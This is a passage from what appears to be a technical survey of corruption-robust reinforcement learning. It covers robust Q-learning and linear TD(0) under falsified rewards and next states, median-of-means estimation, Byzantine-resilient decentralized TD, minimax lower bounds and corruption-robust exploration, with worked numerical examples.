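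The proof avoids this problem because it draws each current state independently, so the following record starts at an unrelated state. Maity and Mitra say that the analysis extends naturally to a single trajectory by blocking arguments, which keep only widely spaced records. But the work they cite for this, their own on asynchronous Q-learning and on temporal-difference learning, deals only with false rewards. With false next states, blocking would preserve the problem only because the learner discards the neighbouring record, which would show that the reported next state is false. The extension therefore needs a reason why the learner cannot compare the reported next state with that record.

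One possible reason is that the data are a shuffled collection of separate transitions. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) tests an attack of this form, which adds noise only to the next state in a random share of the stored transitions. The assumptions of BR-Async-Q are natural here, as long as the learner cannot put the transitions back in order.

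A faulty sensor is different because its false state also appears as the current state in the next record. The experiments in *ADG* (2025) corrupt states in data stored as whole trajectories, where each state is both the next state of one step and the current state of the following step. A learner using such data files rewards and look-ahead values under the wrong pair, and choosing the corrupted records by coin flip no longer keeps their share small for rare pairs. Suppose that a state accounts for 1% of the steps, and that the adversary can corrupt each step with probability 0.01 and always reports this state when it can. About half of all records filed under the state then belong elsewhere, far more than the trimmed mean can tolerate. The theorem for BR-Async-Q does not cover this case. Pollatos and colleagues also assume true current states and actions, but state that a more complicated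 analysis gives similar results without the assumption.

If the adversary changes the transition itself, the learner actually moves to the recorded next state. The following record therefore matches it, and comparing the two does not reveal the corruption. The adversary also influences which state-action pairs the learner visits. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) concerns environments whose transitions are partly adversarial.

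When the learner has a good reason not to compare records, correlation is less of an obstacle than the blocking argument implies. The adversary in BR-Async-Q's model changes only the record, so the path is still an ordinary Markov chain. The true next states after successive visits to the same state-action pair are therefore independent draws, even on a single trajectory, and the Q-table is frozen while the learner collects them. A proof could use all of these draws if it allowed for every possible number of visits. It would need the mixing time only to show that each epoch is long enough for every pair to be visited sufficiently often.

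## Evaluating a fixed policy with linear features

All the robust Q-learning algorithms so far keep a separate entry for every state-action pair, which is impractical when there are billions of states. The weighted sums of features mentioned earlier avoid this, because a short list of numbers, the features, describes each state. Maity and Mitra (2025) built a robust version of TD(0) that uses such features and learns from a single correlated path.

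### What TD(0) converges to

Let φ(s) be the list of d features of state s, scaled so that its length is at most 1, and let θ be the list of d weights. The estimated value is V_θ(s) = φ(s)·θ. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, TD(0) changes all the weights at once:

θ ← θ + α [ r + γ φ(s′)·θ − φ(s)·θ ] φ(s).

The Bellman operator for a fixed policy turns V into R(s) + γ · (average of V(s′)). Applied to a weighted sum of features, it usually gives a function that no weights can reproduce. A projection then picks the closest function that some weights can reproduce, counting squared differences in proportion to how often the policy visits each state. The solution θ* is the list of weights for which these two steps together change nothing:

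V_θ* = projection of (Bellman operator applied to V_θ*).

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD(0) converges to θ* on true data.

In the earlier TD(0) example with two equally likely states and every reward equal to 1, both states have value 10. With a single feature that is 0.5 in the first state and 1 in the second, the second estimate is always twice the first. The closest fit gives 6 and 12, but TD(0) converges to θ* = 6.32, which gives 3.2 and 6.3. The guarantees below mostly bound the distance to θ*, so even reaching θ* exactly can leave a large error in the values if the features are poor.

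### The median of means

Maity and Mitra's algorithm, Robust-TD, estimates averages using the median of means, which splits the data into buckets, averages each bucket and returns the median of these averages. If the true mean is 5 and an adversary inserts two rewards of 1,000, they can distort at most two of the bucket averages, so they have little effect on the median if there are many buckets.

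| Bucket | Rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 1,000 | 336 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 4, 7, 1,000 | 337 |

The median is 6, while the ordinary average of all 15 rewards is 137.6. A third false reward in another bucket would leave a majority of the buckets corrupted and raise the median above 300.

One false reward can corrupt a bucket's average, so the number of buckets must grow with the number of false rewards. For n samples, Maity and Mitra use at least 12εn buckets, so each holds at most 1/(12ε) samples, or 8 at ε = 0.01. The √ε error arises because the average of 1/(12ε) samples has a standard deviation of σ√(12ε), and collecting more data adds buckets without making them larger. If a reward is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, about 92% of buckets of 8 contain only zeros. The median of the bucket averages is then 0 instead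 of the true mean of 1, even if no data is corrupted.

When the data come from a path, the estimator thins them as in asynchronous Q-learning. It keeps one sample in every K = τ·log₂(6N/δ), rounded up, where N is the number of samples before thinning and δ is the allowed failure probability. The same coupling argument lets the proof treat the kept states as independent draws, except with probability at most δ/6.

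For independent draws, the proof counts buckets. With high probability, false samples spoil at most an eighth of them. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of an unspoiled bucket is too high by 4σ√(L/n) with probability at most 1/4, where L is the number of buckets. For the median to be too high by that much, at least half of all buckets must be too high, so at least three eighths must be unspoiled buckets that are too high by chance. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exponentially unlikely as L grows. The number of unspoiled buckets is itself random, so the proof applies the inequality to each possible number separately and adds up the probabilities. The same argument covers a median that is too low. The resulting error is of order

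max(ψ, ρ) · (√ε + √(K·log(N/δ)/N)),

where ψ limits the mean reward in any state and ρ limits the standard deviation of rewards within a state.

For independent data with ε = δ = 0.01, the theorem requires about 11,600 samples, compared with about 2,700 for the trimmed mean. Its proven error bound with unlimited data is smaller, about 1.4σ instead of 3.5σ.

### Filtering the reward part of the update

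The TD(0) update is the sum of two parts. One depends on the features and the current weights, and the other is r·φ(s). False rewards affect only the second part, whose long-run average on true data is b̄, the average of R(s)φ(s). Robust-TD replaces r·φ(s) with an estimate of b̄:

1. For each feature i, add the product of the recorded reward and φ_i(s) to that feature's history.
2. Compute the median of means of each history, with failure probability 1/(dT²). Together, the results form the estimate b̂.
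3. If the length of b̂ exceeds G_t + σ₁, replace b̂ with 0.
4. Update the weights as in TD(0), with b̂ in place of r·φ(s).

Estimating the mean reward of every state separately would require a table with one entry per state, which features are meant to avoid. A robust average of the rewards alone would be compact but would lose the information about which states they came from. The histories in step 1 don't require an entry per state, although they grow with the number of steps.

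The threshold in step 3 uses σ₁, the largest of 1, ρ and the limit on mean rewards, and

G_t = C√d · σ₁ · (√ε + 2·log(12dT³)·√(τ/t)).

Its second part shrinks as data accumulate. The length of b̄ never exceeds σ₁, so b̂ can cross the threshold only if an estimate has failed. All estimates hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 1/T. As in Robust Async-Q, the threshold limits the damage from any failures, which here add only about dσ₁²/T to the mean-square error.

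The learner leaves its weights unchanged during a burn-in of order τ·log²(dT) steps, which can take up much of a run. With 10 features, τ = 18, ε = 0.001 and T = 10⁸, the conditions for the median of means first hold after about 48 million steps.

### The error bound, and how much of it is unavoidable

Let ω be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, which is small if the features nearly duplicate one another or if some direction in them rarely occurs. With the step size α = 4·log T/(ω(1−γ)T), Maity and Mitra prove that, for T large enough, the average of ‖θ_T − θ*‖² is at most of order

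G·σ²τ̄/T + G·σ₁²ε, with G = d/(ω²(1−γ)²),

without logarithms in the first term. Here σ is the largest of σ₁ and the lengths of θ* and the starting weights, and τ̄ is the larger of two mixing times, τ and a similar one for the update. In short, the bound is Õ(τ̄/T) + O(ε).

This bound is on the squared error, so a corruption term of order ε means an error of order √ε, the same as for Q-learning with the trimmed mean. At ε = 0.001, √ε is about 0.032. Similarly, the statistical term of 1/T corresponds to the usual error rate of 1/√T.

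The proof also needs ε ≤ 1/192, or about 0.5%, which the theorem does not state. More careful counting would allow any ε below 1/48. Maity and Mitra's simulations, with 100 states, 10 features and γ = 0.5, include runs at ε = 0.01. Their adversary inserted a bias of 100/ε, and Robust-TD's error still settled near 0.

To show that the corruption term is unavoidable, they adapt the earlier argument about indistinguishable rewards to two environments with one state and one action. In the first, the honest reward is ρ/√ε with probability ε/(4(1−ε)) and 0 otherwise. The second is the same except that the rare reward is −ρ/√ε. In the first environment, the adversary inserts −ρ/√ε half the time, and 0 or ρ/√ε a quarter of the time each. In the second it does the reverse. The recorded reward then has the same distribution in both:

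- ρ/√ε with probability ε/2
- −ρ/√ε with probability ε/2
- 0 with probability 1−ε

The true values in the two environments are 0.25 and −0.25 when ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Any estimator therefore has an error of order ρ√ε/(1−γ) with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two environments.

Maity and Mitra conclude that the upper bound's dependence on the noise and on 1−γ cannot be improved. For the noise, this is true only when ρ is at least as large as both 1 and the limit on mean rewards, because the upper bound contains σ₁ and the lower bound only ρ. They acknowledge that no lower bound shows the factor 1/ω² to be necessary. The factor d seems avoidable. The proof bounds the variance of each of the d histories by a term of order σ₁², but since φ(s) has length at most 1, their variances add up to at most 2σ₁².

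A large G can still correspond to a real failure. Suppose a policy visits 100 states equally often, each state has its own feature, every reward is exactly 1 and γ = 0.9. If the user sets ε = 0.005, a bucket holds at most 16 samples, and a given state is missing from about 85% of the buckets. Most bucket averages for each feature are therefore 0, and so is their median. Robust-TD then estimates every value as 0 instead of 10, even though every reward is correct. The theorem still holds, because its corruption term allows an error of about 700 here, while θ* has a length of only 100. The median of means therefore suits features that are nonzero in most states. For a table, a separate robust average for each state works better.

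### Heavy tails without an adversary

A method that tolerates extreme but true rewards may not tolerate false ones. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) assumes that all rewards are true but allows their variance to be infinite, as can happen with the running times of search algorithms or transmission times in wireless networks. It requires only that the average of |reward|^(1+p) is finite for some p between 0 and 1.

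The algorithm skips an update if its length exceeds b_t = (ut)^(1/(1+p)), where u bounds the mean of the (1+p)th power of the length. After each step, it projects the weights onto a ball of fixed radius. For independently drawn states, the mean-square error of the values shrinks as T^(−p/(1+p)), or roughly as T^(−p) if ω > 0. In a simulation with 64 states and infinite-variance rewards, this algorithm converged, while ordinary TD's error did not go to zero and sometimes grew.

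Cayci and Eryilmaz assume that some weights within the ball reproduce the true values exactly. If none do, an approximation error remains. Robust-TD needs neither this assumption nor the ball, but it requires the rewards to have finite variance.

The limit b_t grows because a fixed limit would keep excluding rare uncorrupted rewards and bias the result. An adversary can exploit this growth by keeping corrupted rewards just below the limit. With p = 1 and u = 100, b_t is about 10,000 after a million steps. At ε = 0.001, corrupted rewards of that size can shift the mean by about 10, although the true means lie between −1 and 1. After 100 million steps the shift can reach 100, and only the ball limits the resulting error.

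### When some of the learners are hostile

Corruption can also enter through messages between learners. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies a network of agents that observe the same states but receive different rewards. Together they estimate the value of their average reward by exchanging weights with their neighbours. Hostile agents, known as Byzantine agents, may send any weights at every step.

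Each honest agent sorts the values it receives for each weight and discards the q largest and the q smallest. It averages the rest with its own value and then makes a TD update with its own reward. The number q must be at least the number of hostile neighbours and less than a third of the number of honest ones. The network must also stay sufficiently connected after the discarding. Wu and colleagues prove that the agents come to agree, and that their mean squared distance from the solution without hostile agents falls to at most a constant times

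D·h²/(1−γλ)².

h² bounds how much rewards differ between honest agents, and D is the number of honest agents divided by the smallest number of values that any of them averages, minus 1. With 20 honest agents, 2 hostile ones and q = 2, a fully connected network has D = 20/18 − 1 = 0.11. If some honest agent hears from only 7 honest neighbours and both hostile agents, D = 20/6 − 1 = 2.33. If all honest agents receive the same reward, h = 0 and there is no corruption term, because any honest agent's data are enough.

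The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back each update reaches to earlier states, and λ = 0 gives TD(0). At γ = 0.9, raising λ from 0 to 1 multiplies the corruption term by 100, but it also lowers the upper bound on the squared approximation error from 10 times the best possible value to the best possible value. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a small λ when rewards differ widely or the network is sparse.

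*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves that no algorithm can exactly evaluate the equally weighted average of the honest agents' rewards when those rewards differ and hostile agents may be present. A hostile agent can behave just like an honest one with unusual rewards, so the others cannot know whether to include its rewards in the average.

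### Why Q-learning with features is harder

Q-learning with features can fail even when all the data are uncorrupted. Suppose there are two states, the first leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and all rewards are 0. The single feature is again 0.5 in the first state and 1 in the second. At γ = 0.9, an update from the first state multiplies the weight by 1 + 0.2α, and one from the second multiplies it by 1 − 0.1α. A learner that follows the actual path spends nearly all its time in the second state, so its weight shrinks to the correct value of 0. But if half the updates use stored transitions from the first state, the weight grows without limit. At α = 0.1, it grows by a factor of more than 10²⁰ in 10,000 updates.

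Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, attribute instability in general to the combination of function approximation, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Q-learning normally has all three, since it evaluates the greedy policy while following another. For TD(0) on the policy's own path, the average update always points towards θ*, with strength at least ω(1−γ) times the distance to θ*. The proof for Robust-TD balances the corruption against this pull. In Q-learning with features, the Bellman operator contracts the largest error, but the projection can enlarge it again, so there may be no such pull.

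Even on uncorrupted data, recent results guarantee little for the unmodified algorithm. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, prove that the mean squared length of the weights falls at a known rate to within a fixed bound if the learner explores in a particular randomised way. The theorem does not show that the weights approach a good solution. The bound also depends on the largest reward, so it does not protect against arbitrarily large false rewards. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise treats convergence to a bounded set as the natural result for the unmodified algorithm, because convergence to a single point generally requires strong assumptions or changes to the algorithm.

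One such change is a target network, a slowly updated copy of the weights that supplies the targets. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) shows that combining this copy with a cap on the estimated values gives a finite-sample guarantee relative to Q*, up to an approximation error. BR-Async-Q already uses a similar frozen table and clipped look-ahead values. Under a fixed behaviour policy, rewards also enter linear Q-learning only through r·φ(s,a), so a robust average could replace this product, as in Robust-TD. Combining the methods therefore looks feasible, but a proof would have to control the corruption and the approximation error together. Maity and Mitra named Q-learning as a next step in 2025, and their later work on asynchronous Q-learning and on batching still uses tables.

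If the behaviour policy changes with the weights, as in the analysis by Liu and colleagues, old records no longer provide a valid estimate of the current average of r·φ(s,a). With neural networks, the update multiplies the reward by a gradient that depends on the current weights, so a robust average would also need fresh gradients for the stored records after every weight change. Liu and colleagues list four analyses of Q-learning with neural networks on true data, but two of them assume that the behaviour policy is already close to optimal.

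## The lowest error any method can reach, and when more data stops helping

All the robust algorithms so far leave a corruption term in the error that more data cannot remove. Batching made this term smaller by removing the factor 1/λ_min, so it is natural to ask how much further a better method could reduce it. For falsified rewards, Maity and Mitra give the answer in their paper on asynchronous Q-learning. For every estimator of Q*, there is a problem on which, with probability at least 1/4, the largest error is at least

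c·σ√ε/(1−γ),

where c is a fixed constant and σ is the limit on the standard deviation of honest rewards. The number of samples does not appear. The theorem covers model-based methods and methods with unlimited computing time, even if they know ε and σ. It assumes Huber contamination and synchronous sampling. A learner that sees only one pair at a time has less information and cannot do better.

### Two processes with identical records

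The proof uses the same two processes as the lower bound for TD(0), each with one state and one action, so the only unknown is the mean reward. Take σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. Honest rewards are 0 except about once in 400 steps, when the reward is +10 in the "positive" process and −10 in the "negative" one. The adversary inserts false records that hide this difference, as shown by the expected numbers of honest and false records among 10,000.

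| Recorded reward | Positive process | Negative process | Total in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 25 honest, 25 false | 50 false | 50 |
| 0 | 9,875 honest, 25 false | 9,875 honest, 25 false | 9,900 |
| −10 | 50 false | 25 honest, 25 false | 50 |

The true mean rewards R behind these identical records are +0.025 and −0.025. Since the process never leaves its state, the mean reward is R at every step, and Q* is R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, the two values of Q* are about +0.25 and −0.25, so any estimator is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of the two processes. The published proof uses a more general inequality and obtains an error of 0.125 with probability 1/4.

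A small change to the example gives a stronger result. The honest ±10 now occurs with probability 0.01, which still keeps the variance below 1. Whenever the coin flip lets the adversary corrupt a reward, it inserts the other process's rare reward 99% of the time and 0 otherwise. The two processes then produce records with the same distribution, in which +10 and −10 each occur with probability 0.0099, but their true means are ±0.1 and their values are ±1. So with σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, no method can guarantee an error below 1 with probability above 1/2. The same construction gives c = 1 in general.

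Clipping comes close to this limit if the user knows that the mean square of honest rewards is at most 1. With unlimited data, clipping at ±10 estimates each mean reward to within 0.21, as calculated earlier, and so Q* to within 2.1. The best possible guarantee for such rewards therefore lies between 1 and 2.1. The trimmed mean's proven bound of 3.5σ per reward is much weaker, allowing an error of up to 35 in Q*.

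The factor 1/(1−γ) comes from the worst-case environment, where the learner collects the uncertain reward at every step. If the learner can collect it only once, as in state 1 of the earlier five-state process, the same adversary causes an error of only 0.1.

The example also has only one state-action pair, so it doesn't cover rarely visited ones. If a strong adversary concentrates the corruption on a pair with visitation share λ, and that pair's action always leads back to the same state, the same construction gives an unavoidable error of about σ√(ε/λ)/(1−γ). With ε = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, this is 3.2, compared with 0.32 in the one-pair example.

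### Assumptions that escape the bound

Assumptions that rule out rare uncorrupted rewards of size σ/√ε lower the limit, as they do for a single mean. In a one-state process, multiplying an estimate of Q* by 1−γ gives an estimate of the mean reward, so dividing any limit on the error in the mean by 1−γ gives a limit for Q*. The table does this for the limits from the section on robust averages, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

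| What is known about honest rewards | Size of a reward that can occur with probability ε | Order of the unavoidable error in Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Fourth moment at most 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Sub-Gaussian with σ = 1 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Always between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Deterministic | No rare rewards | 0 |

When rewards are known to lie between −r and r, the smallest error any method can guarantee for the mean reward is exactly rε/(1−ε). After clipping, the long-run average of the recorded rewards is (1−ε)μ + εc, where μ is the true mean and c is between −r and r. Dividing by 1−ε gives an estimate of μ that is off by at most rε/(1−ε), which keeps the error in Q* to at most 0.101 in the example. No method can guarantee less, because the adversary can make two reward distributions indistinguishable. In one, the uncorrupted reward is r with probability ε/(1−ε) and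 0 otherwise, and in the other it is −r with that probability and 0 otherwise. Their means differ by 2rε/(1−ε), so any estimate must be off by at least half that for one of them.

With deterministic rewards, the median removes the corruption term only if ε is below 1/2. If half the records show 0 and the other half show 1, either could be the true reward.

### The limit for falsified next states

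Maity and Mitra describe the batched algorithm as minimax optimal only when the adversary corrupts only rewards. They don't claim a matching lower bound for falsified next states. In the earlier example, false next states made ordinary Q-learning settle at 9.17 instead of 10. This indicates what such a bound would look like, because 9.17 is the correct value in another process that can produce the same data. The following calculation assumes independent samples and is not a published theorem.

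- In the "permanent" process, the state pays 1 and always leads back to itself. The adversary records the worthless state whenever the coin flip allows it.
- In the "leaky" process, the state also pays 1, but with probability ε the learner really moves to the worthless state and stays there forever. The adversary inserts fresh draws from the true distribution, which changes nothing.

In both cases the record shows the worthless state with probability ε. The rewards are true and identical, so they do not help the learner. The leaky state's value satisfies V = 1 + γ(1−ε)V, and the difference between the two values is

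1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ+γε) = γε / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γε)).

When ε is small compared with 1−γ and γ is close to 1, this is about ε/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) is the future value lost in an exit, and the other arises because an exit can happen at every step. The table uses ε = 0.01.

| γ | Permanent | Leaky | Difference | ε/(1−γ)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 1 |
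| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 100 |

For any estimator, the error in at least one of the two processes is at least half the difference with probability at least 1/2. At γ = 0.9, this means an error of at least 0.41, even though the rewards are noise-free.

A different pair of processes could not raise the lower limit on error much. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) shows that if two models differ by at most β in their transition probabilities and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their values differ by at most the smaller of 1/(1−γ) and β/(1−γ)². With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the maximum difference is 1, compared with 0.83 in the example. Ordinary Q-learning does fairly well here, since the upper bound on its error given earlier, γε/(1−γ)² = 0.9, is little more than twice the unavoidable error of 0.41.

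The squared horizon in the batched algorithm's bound is therefore unavoidable for independent samples. This does not apply to a single trajectory with correctly observed current states, because a learner can detect a false next state by comparing it with the current state in the following record.

### Where extra data stops paying

More data helps a great deal only while the statistical term is larger than the corruption term. Suppose the adversary falsifies only rewards and σ̃ = σ̄, so that the scale of the rewards cancels. For the batched algorithm, the two terms are equal when

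1/((1−γ)^(5/2) √(λ_min T)) = √ε/(1−γ), which gives T = 1/(λ_min (1−γ)³ ε).

For 4,000 equally visited pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 4,000 × 1,000 × 100 = 4 × 10⁸ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With σ̄ = 1, both terms then equal 1, so the total is 2. Four times as much data reduces the total to 1.5, and a hundred times as much to 1.1.

One term shrinks as 1/√T and the other as √ε. At the crossover, doubling the data therefore reduces the total from 2 to 1.71, and so does halving the share of false records. Beyond the crossover, cleaning the data helps more than collecting more. On this scale, 4 × 10⁸ verified records give the same error as an unlimited number of records, 1% of them false.

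With a failure probability of 5%, the logarithms in the theorem multiply the statistical term by about 30 and move the crossover to roughly 4 × 10¹¹ steps. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the crossover depends on the problem than for deciding when to stop collecting data.

A statistically more efficient learner reaches the crossover sooner. If a robust algorithm had the sharper horizon dependence that Li, Cai and colleagues proved for ordinary Q-learning, the simple formula would give 4 × 10⁷ steps instead of 4 × 10⁸. Estimating a single mean reward takes far less data, because its statistical error of σ/√N equals σ√ε after N = 1/ε = 100 samples, when the history contains one false reward on average. The learner needs most of the remaining data to average over next states.

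A smaller corruption term, by contrast, makes extra data useful for longer. If uncorrupted rewards have a known range and the learner clips to it, the corruption term is proportional to ε, and the crossover moves to 1/(λ_min(1−γ)³ε²), or 4 × 10¹⁰ steps. When false next states dominate the error, the crossover becomes 1/(λ_min(1−γ)ε²). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 4 × 10⁹ steps, earlier than the 4 × 10¹¹ steps when only rewards are false, because the corruption term is ten times larger.

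The error in an experiment may level off before it reaches the corruption term. In one simulation, Maity and Mitra used 50 epochs, γ = 0.5 and 4,000 state-action pairs, and varied the epoch length from 1,000 to 10,000 steps. The longest runs had 500,000 steps, but under the formula the crossover comes at 1.6 million or more for the corruption levels they used. The least-visited pair also received at most 2.5 visits per epoch on average, so much of the remaining error could come from too little data.

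### From errors in values to lost reward

Most users care less about the accuracy of a Q-table than about the reward they lose by acting on it. Suppose every entry is within e of Q*, and the policy always chooses the action with the largest entry. The chosen action can be worth up to 2e less than the best one, if its entry is e too high and the best action's entry is e too low. This can happen at every step, so the total loss is at most

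2e + γ·2e + γ²·2e + … = 2e/(1−γ).

In 1994, Singh and Yee proved a similar bound, 2γe/(1−γ), for a policy that looks one step ahead using estimated state values. The extra γ appears because the errors enter one step later. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the bound to learners that consider risk as well as average reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that, under this bound, a 1% error in the values can cause a loss of up to 198%, which corresponds to γ = 0.99. If both percentages refer to the largest possible value and rewards cannot be negative, no policy can lose more than 100%, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

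For an error of 1 at γ = 0.9, the formula for Q-tables allows a loss of 20. This is too pessimistic if the error comes only from wrong reward estimates. Suppose the learner keeps one fixed set of reward estimates, each within b of the truth, and then collects enough true next states for its table to converge. The learned policy is optimal for the estimated rewards. Replacing these with the true rewards changes the value of any policy by at most b/(1−γ), so the learned policy loses at most

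2b/(1−γ).

With b = σ√ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 2, not 20. The argument does not apply directly to the batched algorithm, which re-estimates the rewards in every epoch.

The lower bound for Q* does not by itself imply any lost reward, because the example has only one action. In a small extension, the learner first chooses between two states that it can never leave, and the choice itself gives no reward. One state gives the uncertain reward from the strengthened example, with a mean of either +0.1 or −0.1, and the other always gives 0. The uncertain state has value +1 or −1, so choosing it is worth +0.9 or −0.9 after discounting, compared with 0 for the other state. Because the data are the same in both cases, any method chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/2 in at least one of them, and a wrong choice loses 0.9. A loss of order σ√ε/(1−γ) is therefore unavoidable under Huber contamination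 of rewards, and the previous argument shows that a loss of this order is also attainable.

### When the optimal policy survives

The action gap g is the smallest difference, in any state, between the values of the best and second-best actions. The learned policy is optimal if every entry of the table is within g/2 of Q*. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) derives that the probability of learning a wrong policy is at most 2/g times the average of the largest error in the table. If g = 1 and this average is 0.1, the probability is at most 20%.

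For rewards with finite variance, even a learner that achieved the lowest conceivable error, σ√ε/(1−γ), would need a gap of more than 2σ√ε/(1−γ) for this test to succeed. That is 2 in the running example. The previous example, where the gap is 0.9, shows that a smaller gap can fail to protect the policy. Turning the condition around gives the largest corruption fraction that passes the test:

ε < (g(1−γ)/(2σ))².

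The table compares this with the limit for rewards between −1 and 1, assuming unlimited data and true next states.

| γ | Action gap | Largest ε if σ = 1 | Largest ε if rewards lie between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.25% | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0025% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0025% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.000025% | 0.05% |

The rescaled clipped average can attain the values in the last column, but the σ = 1 column is optimistic because it assumes an error that no known method guarantees. Long horizons make the condition hard to meet. The error grows with 1/(1−γ), but the gap often does not, since a single wrong action may lose only a few steps' reward if the learner can correct it afterwards.

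The test is sufficient but not necessary, because an error shared by all actions doesn't affect which one is chosen. If the adversary raises every recorded reward by 1 and γ = 0.9, every entry is too high by 10, but the order of the actions stays the same.

The true gap is usually unknown, but a user with a proven error bound e can check the learned table instead. If the bound holds and the largest entry in a state exceeds every other entry there by more than 2e, its action is the best one in that state. This check can identify the best action in one state even if the actions in other states are too close to rank.

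## When the learner chooses its own actions and is judged by regret

The robust algorithms described so far get their data from a simulator or a fixed behaviour policy, which keeps sampling every state-action pair whatever the records show. A learner that chooses its own actions also chooses its future data, so a false record can stop it from collecting the true records that would have corrected the error.

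The learner usually acts over T episodes of H steps, each with a fresh start. Regret is the total, over all episodes, of the gap between the expected reward of the best policy and that of the policy the learner used. Most authors compute both expected rewards in the true environment, even for corrupted episodes. Without corruption, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows as √T, so the average regret per episode shrinks as 1/√T.

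The usual way to reach this rate is optimism. The learner adds a bonus of order H/√N to the estimated value of an action it has tried N times, and picks the action with the largest total. It may therefore pick an action because the estimated value is high or because it has tried the action only a few times. The standard example, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), computes the values from estimated rewards and transition probabilities, so it is model-based.

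### How a few false records can end exploration

A learner faces a million episodes, each with a single decision between two actions. Rewards are 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.6 for the good action and 0.5 for the other, and the bonus is √(2·log T/N). The adversary records 0 whenever the learner tries the good action. That action's average recorded reward is then 0, so its total is just the bonus, which drops below 0.5 after 111 tries. The other action's total very probably stays above 0.5 throughout. The learner therefore tries the good action at most 111 times and loses 0.1 in nearly all the remaining episodes, for a total loss of about 100,000. If a behaviour policy tried both actions equally often, 111 false records would be 0.02% of the good action's data.

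Choosing actions at random does not remove the problem. Many algorithms for bandits (problems with one decision per round) divide each reward by the probability of the chosen action, to make up for how seldom they choose it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) points out that an adversary can magnify its effect by corrupting only the rounds with a rare action. If the action has a probability of 1%, the division multiplies the effect of the corruption by 100.

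If the user knows an upper limit c̄ on the number of corrupted episodes, a larger bonus is enough. In the example, the bonus grows by 111/N. The false zeros lower the good action's estimate by at most 0.6 × 111/N, so its total very probably stays above 0.6 and the learner keeps trying it. The inferior action also gets the larger bonus, so if it is worse by Δ, the learner keeps trying it until c̄/N falls to about Δ, which takes about c̄/Δ tries. Each try adds Δ to the regret, so the extra regret is about c̄, whatever Δ is.

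Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, prove a bound of this form for UCBVI. With S states and A actions, and without logarithms and powers of H, the regret is at most of order

√(SAT) + S²A + c̄·SA.

The factor SA arises because the bonus of every state-action pair must allow for the possibility that all the corruption fell on that pair.

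### Why eliminating actions is not enough

Users seldom know such a limit. For bandits, one robust approach keeps a set of actions that could still be the best and chooses among them uniformly at random. Lykouris and colleagues prove that this fails in problems with several steps, even when none of the data are corrupted.

The example works like a combination lock. In each of H states in a row, one of the A actions leads on to the next state and every other action leads to a dead end. Only the right action in the last state earns a reward, which is 1. A learner that chooses actions uniformly at random finds the whole combination with probability A^(−H) per episode. Until then, its data look the same as data from an environment with no reward, where all actions are equally good, so it has no grounds for eliminating any of them. The expected regret is at least T/8 for any number of episodes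 T up to A^H/4. With 4 actions and 11 steps, it is at least 125,000 after a million episodes.

Their main algorithm therefore combines elimination with optimism. It needs no limit on C, which here is the number of corrupted episodes, and works as follows:

1. About log T copies of UCBVI run side by side. Copy ℓ is meant to tolerate 2^ℓ corrupted episodes.
2. A random schedule assigns each episode's data to copy ℓ with probability of about 2^(−ℓ) at most. A copy with 2^ℓ ≥ C therefore receives about one corrupted episode on average.
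3. Before every episode, each copy works out which actions could still be optimal and passes this list to the next less tolerant copy, which must choose from it.
4. The schedule can also switch to a more tolerant copy in the middle of an episode. Otherwise the tolerant copies might never see the states that the others visit.

Each list lasts only one episode, so a good action left out of one list can return in the next. All copies also use the full data, with a bonus enlarged by a term proportional to 2^ℓ.

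The algorithm is model-based and computationally efficient, but its regret bound is of order C√T + C², ignoring factors other than C and T. Ten corrupted episodes multiply the main term by ten, and with C = √T the bound exceeds the largest possible regret.

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the product of C and √T. They treat every policy as one arm of a bandit. Each epoch estimates all policies afresh, and a policy that seems worse than the best by Δ gets about 1/Δ² simulated episodes. A policy that looks 0.1 worse thus still gets about 100 in each epoch, and a good policy that suffered early corruption can recover. With C_R and C_P for the total change in rewards and in transition probabilities, the regret is at most of order

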